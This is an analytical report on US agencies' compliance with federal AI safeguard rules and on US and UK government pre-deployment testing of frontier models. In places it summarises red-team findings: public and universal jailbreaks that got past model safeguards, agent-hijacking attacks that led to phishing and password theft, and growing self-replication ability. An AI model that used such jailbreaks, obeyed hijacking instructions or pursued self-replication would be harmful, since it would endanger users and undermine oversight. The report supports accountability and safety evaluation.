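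| NASA | It had removed non-compliant uses, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Independent review and monitoring protocols unfinished for that use |
| Labor | It had applied every practice and had paused or stopped anything that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from text |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no appeal process listed for the two remaining uses |
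| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still confirming the status of its uses | Some requirements unmet for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | It had not needed to stop anything | No risk levels given |

NASA's spokeswoman also told FedScoop that the agency had completed an impact assessment for all of its AI uses, which is hard to reconcile with its inventory. Under Vought's memo, the independent review is one of the assessment's seven parts, so an assessment without one is incomplete. NASA may have meant a shorter screening, which would be reasonable for hundreds of research projects but isn't what the memo requires for a high-impact tool.

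The VA's update is the most substantial because its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Filling in 810 answers took some effort, but most of the questions are multiple-choice, and the answers don't include how often a tool misses a tumour.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Homeland Security had posted no update and didn't reply. The last three had 171 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. Homeland Security had been working under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

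The Justice Department's delay may have been more than clerical. Before the deadline, FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that the FBI had not completed its required impact assessments and that other parts of the department said theirs were in progress. It is unclear whether they finished in time. Homeland Security eventually posted an update in July.

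Agencies with unfinished safeguards could lawfully keep using their tools if they granted a waiver, but hardly any did. FedScoop found that most inventories didn't mention waivers, and that the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. NASA and the State Department both had gaps in their entries and apparently no waivers to cover them, so at least some agencies seem to have kept using tools without completing the safeguards or granting a waiver.

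### VA's note-taking tool and its chatbots

The inspector general's report gives more detail on one clinical tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft, but an invented symptom or a missing allergy could affect later treatment if nobody notices it.

The tool passes the coverage test because VA continued to treat it as needing safeguards after the official purpose changed. VA classed it as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025, and applied the safeguards while it was still a pilot.

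It is less certain whether the assessment produced real evidence. VA OIG lists testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring among VA's safeguards, and says the tool has a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns in errors. But the report doesn't give an error rate for the tool, or mention a reviewer from outside the project or any change VA made because of a test. The Scribe may well meet these criteria too, but confirming that would require the assessment file.

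The inspectors were more worried about two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA lets staff use both with patient information, but it had not classed either as high-impact, so it did not have to apply the safeguards to them. Staff used them for much the same job as the Scribe. In an internal app where employees shared prompts, the inspectors classed 79 of 135 prompts as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

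VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the output. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. That objection seems right. A department could sensibly treat a chatbot as low-risk for drafting emails and high-impact for drafting medical notes, since the federal inventory is supposed to classify uses rather than products.

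The report cites an outside study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5%. The researchers considered 44% of these errors major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The models also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. These rates don't come from VA's tools, and prompt wording can change them a great deal. VA didn't curate or evaluate the prompts its staff shared, so it had no comparable figures of its own.

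VA also could not have learned much from its accident reports. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which notes a chatbot had written. A manager would therefore probably have filed an AI error under whatever happened to the patient. New York's enforcement agency had a similar problem when it inferred good compliance from a lack of complaints.

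The report also contains direct evidence that the new official purpose influenced a decision about safeguards. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and to push risk management down "to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG notes that this view matches OMB's 2025 memo, but that the memo also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risk. The report concludes that the emphasis on removing barriers influenced VA's oversight decisions.

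This is still only one leader's account. VA might not have assessed the chatbots under the 2024 rules either, and the inspectors didn't compare the two periods. But under the same purpose, VA kept assessing a tool it already regarded as risky and didn't start assessing newer tools with a similar function. A count of completed assessments wouldn't have shown this problem, because it would have excluded the chatbots.

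(The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They explained that this was not high-impact because AI wasn't the principal basis for their decisions.)

An early warning memo, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already prompted VA in January to give its patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee and plan an AI category for the reporting system. In May, the Under Secretary for Health agreed to evaluate whether the chatbots needed the Scribe's safeguards and promised guidance on testing, impact assessments and monitoring. The target date is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline. Meanwhile, the tools keep changing, and VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, which it couldn't do when the inspectors reviewed it.

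Other agencies may have the same gap. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three-quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Most of that use is probably routine office work. But an agency that classifies a chatbot only once, as an office product, won't find out when someone starts using it for decisions about patients or claimants.

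### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the image to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which return possible matches with biographical details. The app can also capture fingerprints and photograph identity documents.

As of January 2026, ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed the app as high-impact and in operation since May 20, 2025. ICE answered all eight multiple-choice questions about safeguards, from testing to appeals, with some version of "in-progress." The answer for operator training was about developing *monitoring* protocols, which belongs to a different question. The error may have come from a wrong selection or a faulty menu, and apparently nobody noticed it before publication.

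ICE met the coverage requirement late. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the app as a new addition since the department's disclosure the previous summer, but agents were already using it by then. The news site 404 Media revealed the app's existence before the government listed it.

There is no public evidence of how well the app works. ICE wrote that it did not train, test or evaluate the models because CBP owns them. CBP may have tested them thoroughly, but ICE still had to test the app in the conditions where its agents use it. A face photographed in the street, perhaps at night and at an angle, is harder to match than one photographed at a passport desk. A useful test would measure how often agents get a wrong match in the field and how often they detain someone because of it.

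ICE also answered "None" to the question about demographic variables, which presumably means that the models don't take race or sex as an input. They could still make more errors for some groups than for others, and the 2025 rules no longer explicitly require ICE to check for that.

Before a federal system gets a full privacy assessment, officials complete a short "privacy threshold analysis" to decide whether it needs one. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* quotes the analysis for Mobile Fortify, in which the privacy officers of both agencies concluded that the app was privacy sensitive and required a full assessment. Biometric Update says the agencies' actions did not match that conclusion. It adds that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the outside watchdog that would ordinarily look into such a case, has been virtually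 incapacitated in Trump's second term.

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the same analysis records several effects on the public. People can't decline to be photographed. The government keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even when they match nothing in its records, and agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship. Yet in January 2026, ICE wrote in the inventory that it would identify potential impacts during the AI impact assessment. The department's privacy staff had already identified some of them, but the unfinished answer in the inventory didn't show this. Their work doesn't appear to have delayed the app.

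By July, Homeland Security had generally filled in its missing answers, FedScoop reported. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes the Mobile Fortify entry after an update dated June 12. The monitoring answer had changed from "in-progress" to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but ICE gave no monitoring results or measure of performance, and still stated that it didn't test or evaluate the models.

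The last test is whether an assessment can change or stop a deployment, and there is no public sign that one did so for Mobile Fortify. ICE used the app for months while its safeguards were unfinished. If they were still unfinished on April 3, ICE should have stopped using the app or obtained a waiver. ICE may have finished them by then and told the public later, but Quinn Anex-Ries was right to ask what happened to such tools between April and July.

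In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies access to a face-matching app that checks a person's immigration status. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to ICE's technology. Even a careful assessment of how ICE agents use face matching would need to be redone for police officers, because their training, supervision and reasons for stopping people are different.

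### Tools that agencies stopped using

The clearest evidence that the assessments have substance would be an agency withdrawing a tool because of what one found. Agencies withdrew a few tools in 2026, but they gave vague public reasons or none.

ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019 to predict who would abscond from its monitoring program. In the July update, the department listed it as retired without explaining why. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. ICE could have learned that from a validation study or from a few officers' complaints. It may also have retired the score because it bought a replacement.

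ICE also retired a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes. It had introduced the tool in January 2026 without having finished the testing, impact assessment or independent review, and withdrew it within about six months. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI resume tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but it isn't clear whether this was the same tool. If it was, the error and the press coverage probably did more to end its use than the assessment did.

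Labor and NASA come closest to describing enforcement of the rule. Both told FedScoop that they had withdrawn uses that fell short, but neither named a tool or a defect. An agency can also stop using a tool because its paperwork is unfinished, which enforces the deadline without showing whether the tool was any good.

### Complete forms and the continuity of the rules

Auditors' reports from 2026 vary widely in how closely they looked. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, an improvement on earlier years, when GAO had found gaps. But GAO was checking whether the information was present, and ICE had answered every safeguard question about Mobile Fortify in that inventory with "in-progress".

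EconoTimes also reports that, in an earlier audit, the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that officials had listed internally but left out of public reporting without formal justification. Filling in the public entries more carefully would not have revealed these uses.

Two broader GAO audits concern what agencies need to assess AI well. In March, GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address the privacy risks of agencies' AI, according to Brookings's summary. GAO wanted OMB to identify known risks and help agencies share ways of testing for them. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones. Otherwise, an agency may repeat the same weak test each time it buys a similar product.

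Anex-Ries is encouraged that the Trump administration kept much of what Biden's had required. Agencies had been working on risk management since March 2024. Anex-Ries takes the continuity as a sign of widespread support for safeguards, which people might otherwise have seen as partisan. This view fits what happened at VA, where officials protected patients from the same tool, Ambient AI Scribe, in similar ways under both administrations.

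But continuity in the text is only evidence of support for having the rules, and an agency can easily support a rule that it applies loosely. Anex-Ries warned in July that the inventory "shouldn't be a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". NASA's reply and the later Mobile Fortify entry both suggest that agencies can report compliance without giving much evidence that they did the work. Completed answers are still useful because they commit an agency to a claim that an inspector can check, but they are poor evidence of compliance until someone checks them.

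Critics outside government argue that Homeland Security and ICE have fallen short of the Trump administration's own minimal transparency rules (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*).

The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive took effect in September 2026 and is mostly in line with the 2025 version, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). It keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But the continuity in the text can mislead, because one change that looks small might matter. The chief privacy officer used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them.

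The more important addition lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. Anex-Ries's colleague Tom Bowman told Wilkinson that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule. He objects that these waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

The officer's waivers must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow OMB's waiver procedure to drop one of OMB's minimum practices. The new power matters more for the department's own rules, such as the surveillance ban. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent officer to be able to construct a justification anyway.

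In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract that could test the directive. The contract is for services for monitoring a million people and flagging potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that if the company uses AI for this work, the agency will assess that use against the directive.

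## 2023 to May 2026: government testing of new AI models in the US and Britain

The chatbots that Veterans Affairs staff used for clinical notes run on general-purpose models, which a few companies develop and sell for many uses. Since 2023, government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, sometimes before the public could use them. Both institutes were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when they were renamed without the word "safety". Unlike the internal reviewers in the federal AI rules, these testers don't work for the organization that wants to deploy the system. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

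### The joint tests of 2024

The US institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that neither agreement was legally binding.

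The first published results came from a test, run jointly with the British institute, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. The testers asked the model questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and tried to trick it into answering malicious requests. They compared the results with those of three earlier models.

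Most of the results were undramatic. The model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best earlier model (35%). On most sets of biology questions it did much worse than human experts, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software.

In most cases the American testers got round the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers also got round them routinely. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. Releasing it wasn't necessarily reckless, since other models had the same weakness and developers have other ways to limit misuse.

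US AISI and UK AISI's second test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, was published in December 2024 and covers the same areas as the first except safeguards. o1 solved 45% of the American hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, helped with the testing, so the work involved national security well before the official purpose included it.

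The two reports also show how rough these measurements were. In November, the upgraded Claude scored 57% on an American test of improving machine-learning programs. In December, it was one of the models compared with o1, and none of the comparison models scored above 49% on what appears to be the same test. On the easier British hacking challenges, none of the comparison models had scored above 36% in November, but the best scored 46% in December. The testers had adapted their software because o1 had trouble using tools, which may explain some of these differences. They called both sets of findings preliminary.

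### The American mandate before and after June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The table compares the new mandate with NIST's 2024 description of the old institute and with the institute's early priorities as reported in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

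| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Evaluate and enhance US innovation while keeping commercial AI secure | New emphasis |
| Innovation | Help accelerate "safe AI innovation" in the US and around the world | Help industry harness the potential of commercial AI | Kept and promoted |
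| Company agreements | Voluntary, with access before and after release | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Risks to test | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Ways to reduce risk, including watermarks for AI-made content | Best practices for security, and voluntary standards | Narrowed |
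| Foreign models | No specific task | Assess adversaries' models for capability, adoption, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
| Global competition | A level playing field for companies, worked out with allies | Assess the state of competition and ensure US dominance of AI standards | Largely new |
| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for US technology | Added |

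Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still test models, work with companies and write guidance. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

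FedScoop was right about the procedure, and Carvao was right about the purpose. The emphasis on innovation wasn't new, because NIST had also justified the old institute by saying it would accelerate innovation. The additions on foreign models and foreign regulation matter more. An office that has to argue against other countries' AI rules has an incentive to keep quiet about any serious danger it finds in an American model. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude risks that nobody has yet observed, such as an AI system escaping human control, although the list of examples isn't exhaustive.

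### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

In its best-known reports under its new name, CAISI evaluates Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. It published the first on September 30, 2025, in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required the center to evaluate China's frontier models. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

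NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. A business choosing between the models would want to know about these differences.

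Some of the claims went beyond the results. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than comparable American ones, but its evidence covered only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but that test can detect a slant toward only one government. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2024 the institutes had stressed that their comparisons served only to interpret the scores.

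In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The full scores are more mixed. Both models scored 40% on one hacking benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5% on the other, against DeepSeek's 36.7%. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi scored 93.1%, the highest of the seven models in the table, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The summary slightly understated Kimi's results, but CAISI published the scores that show this.

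CAISI also found that Kimi agreed with the party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It warned readers not to compare these figures with those in the earlier DeepSeek report, because it had since expanded the set of questions.

CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on May 1, used a considerably better method. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose tasks weren't public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

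To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

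CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. The eight-month estimate depends partly on which subjects CAISI chose, and it gave them all equal weight. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on the only abstract reasoning test in the main table. Choosing the benchmarks in advance prevents testers from picking the ones that favor their side, but someone still has to decide which to include.

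This time CAISI reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI listed this among its key findings even though it didn't suit the official purpose of American dominance. But the published evaluation covers only capability and cost. It has no results on jailbreaks, hijacking or biology, so it is more useful for judging the race with China than for judging what someone could do with the model.

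Two reports from July 2026 covered those risks again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused practical tasks that involved building attacks on software. It answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, so the weakness to hijacking described in the first DeepSeek report is not common to all Chinese models.

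The other was a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which shows that the American and British testers still worked together after both renamings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks should be harder to attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on one benchmark in this report and 21% in the previous report, a much smaller discrepancy than those of 2024.

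CAISI's choice of subjects clearly followed the new purpose, and at first its language did too. The testing itself stayed as good as before and then improved. This is more like the March of Dimes taking on new diseases than like an empty ceremony. But the old institute had published only two joint tests of this kind, so there is little earlier testing to compare with.

### American models and the agreements of May 2026

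CAISI also went on testing American models, mostly out of public view. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how, before deployment, both institutes tested several versions of the filters the company uses to block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, two months after the renaming. The company says the findings helped it strengthen its defences. It has an interest in presenting the relationship as productive, but it also admitted that outsiders had found weaknesses in its product.

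On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI would evaluate the companies' models before release and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but had published far fewer reports.

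The new announcement's title referred to national security testing, while the 2024 announcement had referred to safety research. One stated aim was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". But the agreements also gave testers some of what a serious assessment needs. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from across the government could take part, and testing could happen in classified settings.

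The number of companies with announced testing agreements grew from two to five under the new purpose, but the public could check less of the testing because some of it could now be classified.

### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

Britain renamed its institute a few months before the United States did. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

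Kyle played down the change and promised in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. In the same letter, he asked the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and still allowed that AI systems themselves, rather than the people misusing them, might become dangerous.

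Critics were not reassured. One quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* said the government had earlier promised that the institute would tackle a wider range of harms, including bias, and had now explicitly excluded bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the partnership with the defence ministry's science organization as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of AI.

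Both sides may be right about bias. If the institute had never done much work on it, dropping the subject changed little about its work, but it did end a commitment that people could have held the government to. A grant programme for reducing bias also doesn't replace testing whether a new model discriminates.

### British results since the change

The clearest evidence of what the British institute did next is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023, so it covers work from before and after the renaming. Its main findings include these:

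- **Hacking:** The best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task.
- **Biology:** People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone (95% would be the usual confidence level, and the interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9).
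- **Self-replication:** On 11 simplified tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025.
- **Safeguards:** Testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of malicious request, in every system they tried. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours.

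The institute also studied persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots, topics well beyond the weapons and crime in Kyle's announcement. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions an experiment on political persuasion with over 76,000 participants.

 None of the report's subject areas is bias.

The institute didn't name the models behind most of these results, because it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers. Customers therefore can't tell which company's safeguards lasted 10 minutes. CAISI, by contrast, named Chinese models and gave their scores in detail.

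Britain did name Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, according to AppSec Adventures' summary, also titled *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also the first model to complete the 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

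### An eighth of the budget

The two institutes had similar names and similar access to models, but the American one had a much smaller budget. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of Britain's. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description | More than 100 technical staff |
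| Budget | $10 million a year | £66 million a year |
| Access | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release, with some insight into how companies develop models |
| Range of risks | Mainly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, plus foreign influence and competition | Also loss of control, alignment, influence on people and the resilience of society |
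| Publication | Named reports, mostly on Chinese models after 2025 | Mostly unnamed trends, with some named evaluations |
| Power over releases | None | None |

Britain's institute also has priority access to public supercomputers and more than £15 million for research grants. The American center had trouble even keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days, and the successor stayed for only a few months. (Later in 2026 the center stopped publishing its reports and changed its name again, to CAISSI.)

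CAISI's technical work looks rather impressive given the budget gap, but its tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 relied on Inspect, free software that the British institute developed. A small office with partners can do good evaluations this way, but it can't do many at once or study as many kinds of risk as a larger one.

The institutes' resources may also explain more about their work than their names do. Both governments replaced "safety" with something closer to national security, yet Britain kept studying self-replication and emotional dependence and publishing its findings. The difference between the two countries could come from money, the American focus on competition, or the terms that companies attached to their cooperation. Two institutes are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

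### What a bad result could change

A bad result could lead a developer to fix the problem. Anthropic describes such changes, and Beaumont reports that British tests of biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies added layers of protection over the same period, and jailbreaks took longer to find. The institute attributes differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from government testing.

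Other parts of government, or customers, could take a bad result as a warning, but it couldn't stop a release. If developers had needed to show that nobody could jailbreak their models before releasing them, none of the systems Britain tested would have qualified. A company that disliked the findings could also stop cooperating, which gives the testers a reason to be tactful.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made different decisions about releasing models with broadly comparable hacking scores, and neither the US nor the British government had the power to overrule them. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software, and it didn't offer the model for general use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards that CAISI had switched off for its tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities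 overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5 doing about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% on a benchmark for building software attacks, while GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on a set of hacking challenges.

The testers had even less influence over Chinese models. They usually began testing after the release, and once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The Kimi K3 report came out on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers had found that the model would help to build software attacks without refusing, but they could only tell people about it before the deadline.

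## June to December 2026: classified tests and the halt in public reports

In June 2026, the Trump administration put security agencies in charge of judging how dangerous new American models are, and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its results. The government's testers had never been able to block a release, so publishing was one of the few ways they could influence anyone besides the developers. The new tests may be better than the old ones, but most of the evidence needed to tell is secret.

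### The terms of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2. In it, he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to over-regulate, but accepts that powerful models raise new national security concerns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology industry leaders.

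Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability is above a certain threshold. Agencies measure this ability with classified benchmarks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners can use the model to strengthen their systems before everyone else gets it.

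The government gets at most 30 days, and the period ends when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency) build the tests and set the threshold. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, so that the same official sets the standard and applies it. That is probably right, since the order gives nobody else the job of ruling on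 individual models. Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't work out whether its model exceeds it.

Trump also states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the NSA found that a model could break into most hospital networks, it could warn the developer and the hospitals, but the order would give it no power to delay the release. The warning might improve defences even if the developer changed nothing, because the order sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

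The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning the protection of systems from threats such as cyberattacks. The threshold is consistent with that shift because it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking wouldn't be a covered frontier model.

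### The instruction to stop publishing

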